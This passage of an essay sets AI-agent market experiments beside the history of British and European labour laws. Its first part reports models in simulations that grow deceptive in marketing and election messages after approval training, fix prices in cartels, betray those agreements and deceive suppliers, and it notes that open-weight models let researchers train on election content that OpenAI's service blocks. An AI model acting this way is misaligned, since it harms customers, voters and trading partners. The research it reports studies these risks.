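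The evidence is uneven. GPT-4o scored every set of messages three times, and for Qwen on social media all three scores roughly tripled after training. For Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, two of the three scores were 2.54% both before and after training, so the other score accounts for the whole 14.0% rise. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. El and Zou also repeated the study with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

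The trained Llama was also more persuasive to real people, who chose its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But deception can explain only a small part of the gain in persuasiveness. If every misleading pitch had won and all the others had split evenly, the trained model would have won 51.3% of contests instead of 55.9%. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of milder exaggeration, a seller could have thrown out the misleading pitches and kept most of the advantage. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate stayed at about 50%, so the seller would have become less honest without winning more often.

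The models misbehaved although they were instructed to be truthful, so a company that wanted honest advertising would have a misaligned system by Christiano's definition. Competition matters earlier, when it gives the company a reason to train on approval. The study therefore supports the worry that competition makes alignment harder to maintain, but it doesn't show that aligned systems would fail. It also doesn't involve a race, since the untrained rival never responded.

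When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They could still train Llama and Qwen on the same task, because anyone can download those models and train them without permission. This resembles the problem of a firm that a labour rule doesn't reach.

Competition can also work in the user's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves this for an idealized case in which a user consults several AI systems, none of which shares the user's interests exactly. The proof assumes that the user's interests are a weighted average of the systems' interests, and that any one system could lead the user to the best decision by answering as a perfectly loyal adviser would. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching to those answers, so each already does at least as well as it would if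 the user made the best decision. Because the user's interests are a weighted average of theirs, the user does at least as well too. The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* didn't have this protection. They saw two messages and had no way to check them, and El and Zou suggest that real users who know more might punish fabrication.

### Price wars between AI-run shops

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market that looks more like Critch's story. Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for a simulated year. Each unit cost the firm $1, and each firm also paid $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrived each day, compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market permanently.

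When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, 87% went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT 5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged around three and a half times what the product cost them. Each figure comes from only three runs.

Karten and colleagues then told firms never to sell below cost. When three of the five firms had this instruction, over 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt. When all five had it, the share of Gemini firms that went bankrupt fell to 7%. But when customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even if all five had the instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then gets every sale, so a firm can follow the instruction and still go bankrupt because a rival charges a cent less.

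This is the closest any of these experiments comes to faithful agents producing a result that no owner wants. But selling below cost loses money on every sale, so it isn't tempting in the way dropping a labour standard is, unless a firm hopes to outlast its rivals and raise prices later. The Sonnet firms stayed in business in the same market without any agreement. Bad pricing probably explains the result better than a true dilemma does, and a more capable AI might not make that mistake.

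In a further test, Karten and colleagues trained a small model to keep the market stable. Firms run by this model held their prices, and 84% to 99% of them survived. Survival among their untrained rivals rose from zero to 68%. Unlike in the example of the two firms and the fine, keeping the floor didn't put a firm at a disadvantage. However, the rivals were fixed copies of an untrained model, so they could not learn to exploit firms that kept their prices up.

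### Agreements between sellers

A price floor that keeps shops in business can also let them overcharge customers as a cartel. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, lets models run rival vending machines in a simulation. In a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch story that Reece (2026) quotes.

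*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same game, adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never stepped in. The expected penalty pF in the earlier formula was therefore zero, and the agreement collapsed as the theory predicts. Sol was also doing its job of earning more than its rivals.

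How often models collude varies a lot. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs report, says that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion among three newer models over four games. All three earned less in competition than alone (GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 instead of $14,428), but this isn't a social loss if the difference went to customers as lower prices. All three also deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories. But a shop with no rivals can also profit by cheating a supplier, so this deception isn't clear evidence of competitive pressure.

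Sellers may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had AI agents sell identical goods to customers who always chose the cheapest seller. Textbook theory predicts a competitive price close to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading both sellers' full price history kept prices well above that level when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of past results and revised their plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

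Instructions can greatly change the prices that agents charge. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents that valued future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price when they ran on one model and 57% more when they ran on another. Such agents charged 29% less than the competitive price when they were explicitly told not to collude.

When agents get higher prices for sellers, the sellers benefit and their customers pay more. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these agents are directly aligned but not socially aligned. This is a different problem from competition that leaves every user worse off. The experiments lend some support to Kosoy's hope that AI could help rivals cooperate, though in these markets cooperation between sellers is bad for the public.

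### Stronger and weaker representatives

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude briefly interviewed each person about what to buy and sell, and each person received a $100 budget. The agents then bargained without human help. In the market where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

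Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the model used in the real market, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

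The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Perhaps people can't tell when their agent is weak, or a few dollars didn't matter to volunteers who were spending the company's money.

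*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same pattern with a list of 100 real products, including cars and homes. More capable agents consistently earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers. These results support Kulveit's point that a loyal representative may not be enough if the other side has a better one. However, they concern how people divide the gains from trade, and the other side gained whatever one side lost on price. Differences in capability between agents could soon matter outside experiments, since Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

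### Whether the agents were faithful

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites as evidence establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. That matters because a group of agents can also do badly for ordinary reasons. In the four test environments of *Worse Together* (2026), giving several users an agent each often worked worse than giving them one shared coordinator, partly because agents left work unfinished or never received a user's request.

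The agents in the shop and pricing experiments mainly pursued profit, so competition had little else to erode. A better test would start with owners who want something besides money, such as privacy or shorter hours for their staff. Researchers would first check that each agent protects this value when it has no competitors, then add competitors and see whether the agent's owner gives the value up.

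The simulations also leave out much of what restrains real firms, including courts, repeat customers and managers who read the accounts. Results can change with a newer model or with the number of prices a customer sees, so the percentages are poor forecasts for a real economy. None of these markets had an inspector who could fine cheats, so the experiments didn't test whether an enforced standard would hold.

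## Britain's Factory Acts, 1802 to 1867

Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, after three decades of laws that almost nobody enforced. The Factory Acts limited the ages and hours of workers, at first in a few textile mills and eventually in most manufacturing. The mills competed hard with one another. A single Parliament could regulate them all, but it had no authority over mills abroad.

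| Act | Whom it covered | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1802 | Pauper apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Minimum age of 9; 12 hours a day under 16 |
| 1825 | Under-16s in cotton mills | 69 hours a week |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | Minimum age of 9, except in silk; 48 hours a week for ages 9 to 12; 12 hours a day for ages 13 to 17 |
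| 1844 | Women as well | 12 hours a day for women; 6½ for children, but a minimum age of 8 |
| 1847 | Women and ages 13 to 17 | 10 hours a day from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Women and ages 13 to 17 | 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays, within fixed times |
| 1853 | Children | The same fixed times |
| 1864 | Potteries, match-making and several other trades | Most of the textile rules |
| 1867 | Most other manufacturing | Most of the textile rules |

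### Laws without inspectors

The Act of 1802 covered pauper apprentices, children whom parishes sent to remote water-powered mills that couldn't find enough local workers. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) describes one such mill, Quarry Bank in Cheshire, whose owner housed, clothed and fed his apprentices but paid them no wages. The Act relied on unpaid local visitors to check conditions. The Acts of 1819 and 1825 covered other children in cotton mills, but they created no inspectors either.

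In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx complains that Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting any money to enforce them. Marx was hardly neutral, but his chapter on the working day quotes the government's own reports at length. According to one, mills before 1833 worked children all night, all day or both. This lack of enforcement corresponds to a p close to zero in the earlier example of the two firms and the fine, so the size of the fine hardly mattered.

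### Four inspectors and a fifteen-hour day

The Act of 1833 created four salaried inspectors and made two hours of schooling a day a condition of employing a child under 13. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle notes that many owners claimed they needed children to keep their products competitive. Silk manufacturers had the most success with this argument. They said that the Act would force their mills to stop work, and Parliament let them go on employing young children for ten hours a day.

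Parliament didn't want to limit men's hours. The commission that prepared the Act therefore suggested that mills keep the men and machines working by employing two sets of children, one until early afternoon and the other until evening. This original relay system was legal.

Owners soon found another way to use relays. The Act limited how long each person could work, but those hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. An owner could give each child different mealtimes and different times to start, stop and restart work. To prove an offence, an inspector had to add up one child's scattered hours over the day. In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they couldn't enforce the law against this system.

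By then some manufacturers who obeyed the Act were petitioning Parliament about competitors who didn't. Like the honest firm in the earlier example, they were paying to comply with a rule that their rivals ignored.

The Act of 1844 targeted the new relays by counting the hours of all children and young people from the time the first of them began work in the morning. If one started at eight and another at ten, both had to finish at the same time. Owners had to set the factory clock by a public one, such as a railway clock, and post the working hours and mealtimes on the wall. They also had to keep certificates of children's ages and records of their school attendance. In return, manufacturers got the minimum age lowered from nine to eight.

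The Act also put women under the same limits as young people. Men's hours remained unregulated, but most processes needed women or children as well, so the men usually stopped work when the others did. Between 1844 and 1847 the twelve-hour day became the norm in the regulated mills.

### How owners evaded the ten-hour day

The Act of 1847 reduced the daily limit for women and young people to eleven hours that July and to ten in May 1848, but kept the fifteen-hour period within which they could work. After an hour and a half for meals, that period had room for 13½ hours of work. By staggering shifts, an owner could therefore run the mill for 3½ hours beyond the ten-hour limit, compared with 1½ hours beyond the old twelve-hour limit. Owners told the inspectors that the rules against staggering had been "comparatively harmless" before but were now a "grievous hardship".

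Some owners dismissed up to half of the women and young people they employed and put men on night work. Others claimed that the meal breaks required by law could fall before nine in the morning and after seven at night, which would have let them run their factories for ten hours without a pause. The government's lawyers rejected that reading.

A gap in the 1844 Act was more useful to factory owners. The Act barred children who had worked in the morning from working after 1 p.m., but it didn't say when children who started later had to finish. Owners could bring these children in at 2 p.m. and keep them until 8.30 p.m. to help the men after the women had gone home. In July 1850, 257 factories were using 3,742 children this way.

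Mills evaded the limits on working hours mainly by staggering shifts. Some divided their workers into twelve or more groups whose membership kept changing. They called people in for half an hour or an hour at a time and moved them between rooms or between factories. A worker paid for ten hours might have to remain available for fifteen.

The authorities didn't stop mill-owners from using relays. In August 1848, after many petitions from owners, the Home Secretary advised inspectors not to prosecute owners for this unless they had reason to think that somebody had actually worked longer than the law allowed. The inspector for Scotland complied. His English colleagues kept prosecuting, but had to do so before local magistrates, who were often mill-owners themselves.

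In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked the inspector to approve a relay scheme, and the inspector refused. A few months later another spinner came before the Stockport magistrates for using the same scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted the man, and Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, won the magistrates' support in one, and decided that further prosecutions would be useless. A return for his district listed 114 owners running their mills by shifts, and the number was rising fast.

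Historians disagree about how typical such defeats were. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that most prosecutions under the Acts had ended in conviction, and the economist Clark Nardinelli suggested an explanation in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). But a high conviction rate is weak evidence that owners obeyed the law, because inspectors chose which cases to bring. Horner, for example, would have raised his conviction rate if he had stopped prosecuting relay cases.

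In February 1850 a higher court, the Court of Exchequer, ruled that the owners were acting against the intention of the 1844 Act but that its wording was too defective to stop them. Many owners who had held back then adopted relays. Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held angry meetings, and some employers also complained that one law applied in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire. Owners in large towns could find the spare workers that relays required, while owners in the country couldn't.

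### The amendment that worked

The Act of 1850 gave owners an extra half-hour on weekdays in exchange for a short Saturday, and it required women and young people to do all their work between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. With an hour and a half for meals, that left 10½ hours, exactly the new limit, so owners no longer gained anything by staggering shifts. Inspectors did not have to follow workers from room to room to prove an offence, because finding a woman at her machine at seven in the evening was enough.

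Opponents warned that the change would put a third of relay workers out of work, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament passed it anyway, and even Marx accepted that it ended the relay system for good. The change didn't cover children, so owners could still use them to keep men working late until the Act of 1853 prevented this.

The change made offences much easier to see, which raised p without requiring a higher fine. Women and young people gave up the ten-hour day they had won on paper for a slightly longer one that inspectors could enforce.

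### Employers who asked for a law

The Staffordshire potteries stayed outside the Acts until 1864, although a government investigator had visited 173 of them in 1840 and 1841. *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, a local history page, reports that by 1863 the district had 180 factories and 30,000 workers, 4,500 of them under 13. Boys turned the potters' wheels and carried wet plates into drying rooms. According to Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury, who had campaigned for the Acts since the 1830s, told the House of Lords in July 1863 that a doctor had measured 120 to 148 degrees Fahrenheit in three of these rooms. The children worked from 6.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., and sometimes until eight or nine.

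Twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the government a formal petition. They deplored the harm to children but said they couldn't prevent it "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". They concluded that "some legislative enactment is wanted". Marx, who quotes the petition from an official report of 1863, dates it to the start of that year. It was probably older, since it asked for a commission of inquiry and one was already at work by then.

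The minister H. A. Bruce summarized the firms' reasoning when he presented a bill to the Commons in 1864. According to Hansard, their memorial said that only some of the employers would consent to an agreement. Marx took this as proof that competition prevented any firm from shortening children's hours voluntarily.

Besides competition, the firms faced an obstacle in their own workmen. Adult potters employed many of the boys themselves, and some did little work on Monday and Tuesday, then kept the boys late for the rest of the week to make up the time. *Once a Week*, a magazine that described the memorial in September 1863, said that manufacturers couldn't control these men without the help of the law. The men had also threatened to leave if steam engines replaced the boys at the wheels. So the firms wanted a law to help them control their workmen as well as to bind their rivals.

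The manufacturers also disagreed with the government about what the law should contain. The bill let children work from age eight if they attended school for part of the day. William Copeland, a manufacturer who sat in Parliament, wanted to ban work under ten and allow at most 7½ hours a day after that. Other members who spoke for the district objected to half-time schooling. *The Spectator* reported in June 1864 that the bill passed its second reading without a vote.

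Marx says that when raw cotton became expensive, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn later made their own agreement to shorten hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to help.

According to Hansard, the Commons received two further bills in March 1867, one to extend the Factory Acts and the other to regulate hours of labour. As passed, the first covered several named industries and any manufacturing premises with at least fifty workers. The second covered smaller workshops but left enforcement to local authorities, many of which did little. Reformers had reason to expect this. Shaftesbury had told the Lords in 1863 that about 2,000 boys were still climbing chimneys despite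 an Act of Parliament, because country magistrates wouldn't impose the penalties. He also said that twelve foreign countries had by then passed their own labour regulations.

### Senior's last hour

Nassau Senior, professor of political economy at Oxford, made the best-known argument against a shorter working day. He claimed in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) that a cotton mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of the day.

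Senior imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 of it in the building and machinery and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. The mill ran for an average of 11½ hours a day and sold £115,000 of goods a year, so each of the 23 half-hours accounted for £5,000 of annual sales. Senior said that twenty of those half-hours only replaced the capital and one paid for wear and tear. That left two half-hours, worth £10,000 a year, as net profit. By this reasoning, a day one hour shorter would wipe out the net profit, and a ten-hour day would leave nothing even for wear and tear.

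DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this an analytical blunder. The £100,000 that supposedly replaces the capital is the mill's yearly spending on cotton, coal and wages, since the owner spends and recovers his £20,000 about five times a year. He doesn't replace the whole building every year, and Senior had already counted its wear separately. A mill that runs fewer hours uses less cotton and coal, and it may pay less in wages.

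| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, by Senior's reckoning | 10½ hours, if materials and wages fall in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
| Wear and tear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £8,700 |

With a ten-hour day, the corrected profit is about £8,000. Senior's conclusion follows only if the mill spends as much in the shorter day as in the longer one.

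Senior seems to have partly noticed the problem. When he considered a thirteen-hour day, he added £2,600 of capital for materials and wages, almost exactly in proportion to the extra time. But the owner would spend that sum about five times a year, roughly £13,000 in all. Only about £2,000 of the £15,000 in extra sales would therefore be extra profit, whereas Senior thought net profit would more than double.

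Wages complicate the correction. Suppose they make up half of the £100,000 (an invented figure) and workers get the same daily pay for fewer hours. Profit then falls to about £4,300 with a 10½-hour day and £1,500 with a ten-hour day, so the owners' fear was reasonable if pay stayed the same.

Pay fell along with hours. Marx quotes an inspector's report on men who had earned ten shillings a week. They lost one shilling in a general wage cut during the slump of 1847, and then another 1s 6d because of the shorter day. The second cut took a sixth of their remaining nine shillings, matching the reduction from twelve hours to ten, so these workers bore the cost of the shorter day themselves, at least at first. Many of them said they still preferred ten hours. When Horner and his assistants questioned workers in Lancashire, including 10,270 men in 181 factories, about 70% favoured the ten-hour day.

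Senior reports that in 1837 Horner, a factory inspector, agreed that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences" and that the working classes would suffer first. Horner thus at first shared the forecast of the factory owners who later accused him of sacrificing workers to his principles.

### Foreign mills and the cotton trade

Senior's warning about foreign competition doesn't depend on his faulty arithmetic. He believed that mills abroad usually ran for 13 to 16 hours a day, and he estimated that Britain exported three-quarters of its cotton goods. Leading spinners of fine yarn had calculated that a ten-hour day would raise prices by 16%. Senior feared a spiral in which higher prices reduced sales, lower output raised the cost of each item, and foreign goods became cheaper as rival producers expanded. He thought Britain would never regain the markets it lost. In a Commons debate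 recorded in Hansard, an opponent of a ten-hour bill compared the cut in hours to a tax of twopence a pound on cotton. He said the member for Tamworth had shown, a few nights earlier, the great evil of a tax of only five-sixteenths of a penny.

The regulated industries did not collapse. Marx, a critic of the factory owners, describes the industries' growth between 1853 and 1860 as "wonderful". In 1860 the cotton trade was so short of workers that recruiting agents searched the farming counties of southern England. When they failed, manufacturers asked the government to send them children from workhouses. The manufacturers had not lost their customers to countries with longer working hours, although an inspectors' report of 1855 found that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones.

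Former opponents of the Acts changed their minds. Bruce told the Commons in 1864 that he believed every member who had opposed them now admitted his mistake. He was promoting a bill, so he had reason to exaggerate, but Charles Adderley, a Conservative from the potteries' county, said much the same. British owners evidently hadn't lost enough business to foreign mills to turn them against the rules permanently.

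The trade also benefited from Parliament abolishing import duties on grain and raw cotton in the 1840s, and from Britain's long lead in machine spinning. Exports might have grown even faster with a longer working day. The boom disproves Senior's forecast of ruin, but we can't use it to measure what the Acts cost.

### Whether the Acts reduced child labour

Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) challenged the view that the law had rescued children from the mills, arguing that the employment of children under 13 was already falling before 1833. Some early figures support this. In a survey of 143 water-powered mills in 1788, two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery were children, while in a survey of 982 mills in 1835, 43% of all workers were under 18. The surveys measured slightly different things, but the difference is large. One likely reason is the spread of steam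 power, since water mills employed proportionally more children.

The inspectors' figures that Nardinelli used also show a sharp drop just as enforcement began. Children under 13 made up 15.9% of textile factory workers in 1835 and 7.9% in 1838. The switch from water to steam power can't explain a drop this sharp. Nardinelli put the children's share at about 14% in steam mills and 21% in water mills, so even if every water mill had switched to steam, the total would have fallen only to about 14%. Either the law had an effect or owners began to hide the children. Nardinelli reasoned that before 1833 owners had no motive to understate how many children they employed, because dependence on children was an argument against regulation. Once inspectors started work, owners had good reason to report children under 13 as older.

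To find working children whom the 1851 census had missed, You and Tertzakian used the school attendance books of Quarry Bank and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. They searched the census returns for children aged 8 to 12 who appeared in the books during census week. The census recorded only 116 of the 184 children they found as working in cotton, and listed nearly all the others as "scholars".

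They corrected the census for this error and estimated that at least 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851. The inspectors had counted only 33,000 in 1838, so You and Tertzakian doubt that the early Acts caused a lasting fall. But the two totals aren't directly comparable, because the inspectors counted children in factories, whereas the census recorded people by trade and probably included children who helped at home.

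Their evidence from inside the mills is stronger. Children's share of the workforce at the Strutt mills rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22.0% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children then stayed roughly stable until 1860 and fell most sharply afterwards. But these mills were among the largest and most modern in the country, and You and Tertzakian argue that such firms could better afford to set up schools and organize two sets of children. If small mills stopped hiring children while large ones continued, the national share could have fallen even though the Strutt mills changed little.

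Counting child workers also doesn't measure the Acts' main aim, which was to shorten children's working day rather than to stop them working. A child of ten who still had a job in 1851 could legally work only 6½ hours a day, instead of the twelve or more that were common before 1833. Children's lives could therefore have improved greatly even if the number employed stayed the same.

Scholars also disagree about why children worked. Nardinelli treats child labour as a sensible response by families to the conditions of the time. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, asks whether a model of individual choice can realistically describe the decisions that sent young children into such workplaces. If it can't, a fall in child employment after the law is easier to count as a gain for the children.

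Regulation burdened some mills more than others, which may help explain who supported it. Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the 1833 Act benefited owners of large steam mills at the expense of water mills. Limits on hours hurt water mills more because they employed more children and needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low or flooded. This argument fits the evidence on who employed children, but it explains the fight over the ten-hour day less well, because many of the owners who opposed that limit were in Lancashire, the centre of steam-powered spinning. They could have gained from the 1833 Act and still lost from a ten-hour day if it made them stop their engines early.

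## European labour laws and trade treaties before 1914

Britain's Parliament could regulate every British mill, but before 1914 no authority could do the same for Europe. A government that shortened the working day therefore had to consider competition from neighbours that did not. Labour laws multiplied as trade grew, although they should have weakened if competition had been the deciding factor. Economic historians have tried to work out whether trade helped to spread them.

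### Governments that gave way

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, built up social insurance but refused to add labour laws. He said Germany could set a normal working day on its own only if it were "surrounded by a Chinese wall" and economically self-sufficient. Huberman and Meissner, who quote the remark, also mention that Canada delayed limits on women's work because of competition within North America. Like Facebook's warning about Chinese companies, these cases are weak evidence of real competitive pressure.

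Finland and Sweden provide a stronger case. In 1889 Finland limited children aged 12 to 14 to 6½ hours of work a day. Two years later it raised the limit to 8½ hours because exporting firms were losing ground to rivals. Sweden then let 13-year-olds work ten hours a day instead of six. Huberman and Meissner take the case from Rahikainen's *Children and "the right to factory work"* (2001). It looks like a short race to the bottom, and neither country went back to having no law. But ten hours is a long day for a 13-year-old, so a law can lose much of its value while remaining in force.

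### The Swiss Factory Act

In the early 1870s, Swiss cotton employers lobbied against limits on working hours to protect their markets at home and abroad, and persuaded the National Council, one of the two chambers of parliament, to delay the first federal labour laws. The employers weren't the only obstacle, because the federal government's right to regulate factory hours came only with a clause in the constitution of 1874 (Dawson, 1897, *Social Switzerland*).

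Three years after gaining that right, Switzerland passed a strict Factory Act in 1877 without waiting for its neighbours. The act barred children under 14 from factories and women from night and Sunday work. It limited all factory workers, including men, to eleven hours a day and ten on Saturdays. Voters approved it by 181,204 to 170,857, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Loi fédérale concernant le travail dans les fabriques*.

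Foreign competition then led to an exception to the Act. *Nüsperli* (Keller 2026) describes a debate in 1880 in the parliament of Ticino, the Swiss canton next to Italy. A federal inspector had reported three factories there for employing children. Members objected that silk mills had to train children before the age of 12, and that factories in Como, just across the border, could hire them at nine. The parliament sided with the mills, which went on employing 12-year-old girls until 1897. British silk manufacturers had won a similar exception in 1833. Ticino didn't match Como's age limit, though, and the rest of the Act stayed in force.

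Enforcement was uneven. The three federal inspectors could only report offences, and the local authorities who had to prosecute were often reluctant. One inspector found many children under 14 in the same factory three years running. When the case reached court, the owner paid five francs, the lowest fine the Act allowed. The Act also didn't cover families who did embroidery and other work at home. Dawson puts the number of home workers at over 100,000, about half as many as worked in the regulated factories.

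Even so, the limit on hours seems to have made a difference. When the government surveyed factories in 1895, every worker in cotton spinning worked the maximum of 65 hours a week. Some of those mills would presumably have run longer if the law had allowed it. Employment in textiles grew by only 0.4% between 1888 and 1895, while factory employment as a whole grew by about 26%. Employers had predicted something like this, but there was also a tariff war with France in those years, so we can't attribute the stagnation to the Act.

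### Conferences without binding power

After raising its own standards, Switzerland tried to persuade other countries to do the same. In 1881 it invited the main industrial states to a conference, but the response was discouraging. It tried again in 1889, and governments had just agreed on a programme when Germany asked to host the conference. The *Report on International Action and Machinery Regulating Labor and International Labor Opinion* (1919), a US government document, describes what followed. Fourteen European countries met in Berlin in 1890, but their delegates could only make recommendations, and no government called a second conference to turn these into a treaty. The Swiss delegate argued for a minimum working age of 14, but the conference recommended 12, or 10 for southern countries.

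In 1900 a group of reforming statesmen, economists and professional men founded a lobby, the International Association for Labour Legislation, in Paris. It set up an office in Basel in 1901. The association had no power over governments, but at its request Switzerland called official conferences at Berne in 1905 and 1906. These produced two treaties, one against white phosphorus in matches and the other against night work for women. Every government at the 1906 conference signed the treaty on night work.

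The night-work treaty seems to have changed national laws. In Huberman and Meissner's data, seven countries, including Sweden, banned night work for women in 1909 alone. According to the historical handbook *Sweden*, the Swedish government drafted its bill to fit the treaty. Parliament rejected the bill in 1908 after fierce opposition from women, then passed it the next year. So labour laws spread partly through an agreement among many states, and trade between pairs of countries can't fully explain their spread.

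### Copying a trading partner's laws

Huberman and Meissner followed five laws in 17 countries from 1881 to 1913:

- factory inspection
- a minimum working age of 12
- a ban on night work for women
- an eleven-hour limit on women's working day
- compensation for accidents at work

For each pair of countries and each year, they checked whether the first country adopted at least one law that the second already had. For instance, France introduced accident compensation in 1898 and Belgium in 1903, so 1903 counts as a year in which Belgium moved towards France. This would sometimes happen even if governments ignored each other, so they tested whether it happened more often between close trading partners.

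To measure how closely two countries traded, they used a trade cost, τ, which compares what the countries sell at home with what they sell to each other:

τ = [(A's home sales × B's home sales) ÷ (A's exports to B × B's exports to A)]^(1/20) − 1

The exponent reflects how easily buyers switch between home and foreign goods. Huberman and Meissner assumed a value for this rather than measuring it. The more two countries trade, the lower τ is. If each country sells 66 times as much at home as to the other, τ is about 0.52, equivalent to a tariff of 52%.

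Countries were more likely to adopt a partner's laws when trade costs between them were low, but the effect was modest. In any given year, a country moved its laws towards a given partner's about 8% of the time, and a fall of 0.1 in trade costs (τ) raised that chance by roughly half a percentage point.

The effect of trade also depended on how much a law cost. Huberman and Meissner classed inspection and accident compensation as cheap and limits on women's and children's work as costly, following delegates at the 1905 Berne conference. Closer trade made countries more likely to copy the cheap laws (151 instances) but made no detectable difference to the costly ones (90 instances). Countries were more likely to adopt the costly laws if they were richer and if more of their people voted. Trade doesn't seem to have held back the costly laws, though we would expect it to in a race to the bottom.

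Huberman and Meissner suggest that a country could satisfy a trading partner by passing a cheap law as a sign that stricter ones would follow. In their data, countries that had already matched a partner on one kind of law were more likely to match it on the other. Inspection was cheap, but partly because governments hired so few inspectors. The British Factory Acts showed that a limit on hours does little without inspection, and a country that copied only the inspectorate gave its inspectors less to enforce.

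One new law could count several times, once for each partner that already had it. By the dates in Huberman and Meissner's table, the 241 instances come from fewer than 60 new laws. They report that the overall result held when they allowed for this. They also had to leave out about a fifth of the possible cases because the partner had no law to copy. They tested statistically whether this distorted the result and found no clear sign that it did. But when they analysed countries one at a time instead of in pairs, they found no consistent effect of partners' laws. They attribute this to a cruder measure of foreign influence.

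The method has a bigger weakness as a test of erosion, because it records only whether a law existed. Finland isn't among the 17 countries, and Sweden counts as having kept its child labour law even though the country lengthened children's working day. The study can therefore show whether trade discouraged new laws, but not whether trade weakened existing ones.

### The tariff war between France and Switzerland

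Huberman and Meissner attribute their result to market access. A country that shortens its working day raises its own costs, which helps foreign sellers much as a tariff cut would. It can then threaten to shut out goods from countries that don't pass similar laws, or offer lower tariffs to those that do. Either would be a market-access condition applied to a whole country's goods instead of one firm's.

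Huberman and Meissner's example of a threat is the tariff war of the early 1890s. In 1892 France limited women's work and introduced a new tariff with a general and a lower rate. It failed to agree terms with Switzerland, and over the next two years Swiss exports to France fell by about 30%, while French exports to Switzerland fell by about 7%. France had been taking nearly a fifth of Swiss exports and Switzerland only 6% of French ones, so the Swiss had more to lose. On their account, the Swiss backed down, and in 1894 Switzerland accepted a ban on night work and an eleven-hour day for women.

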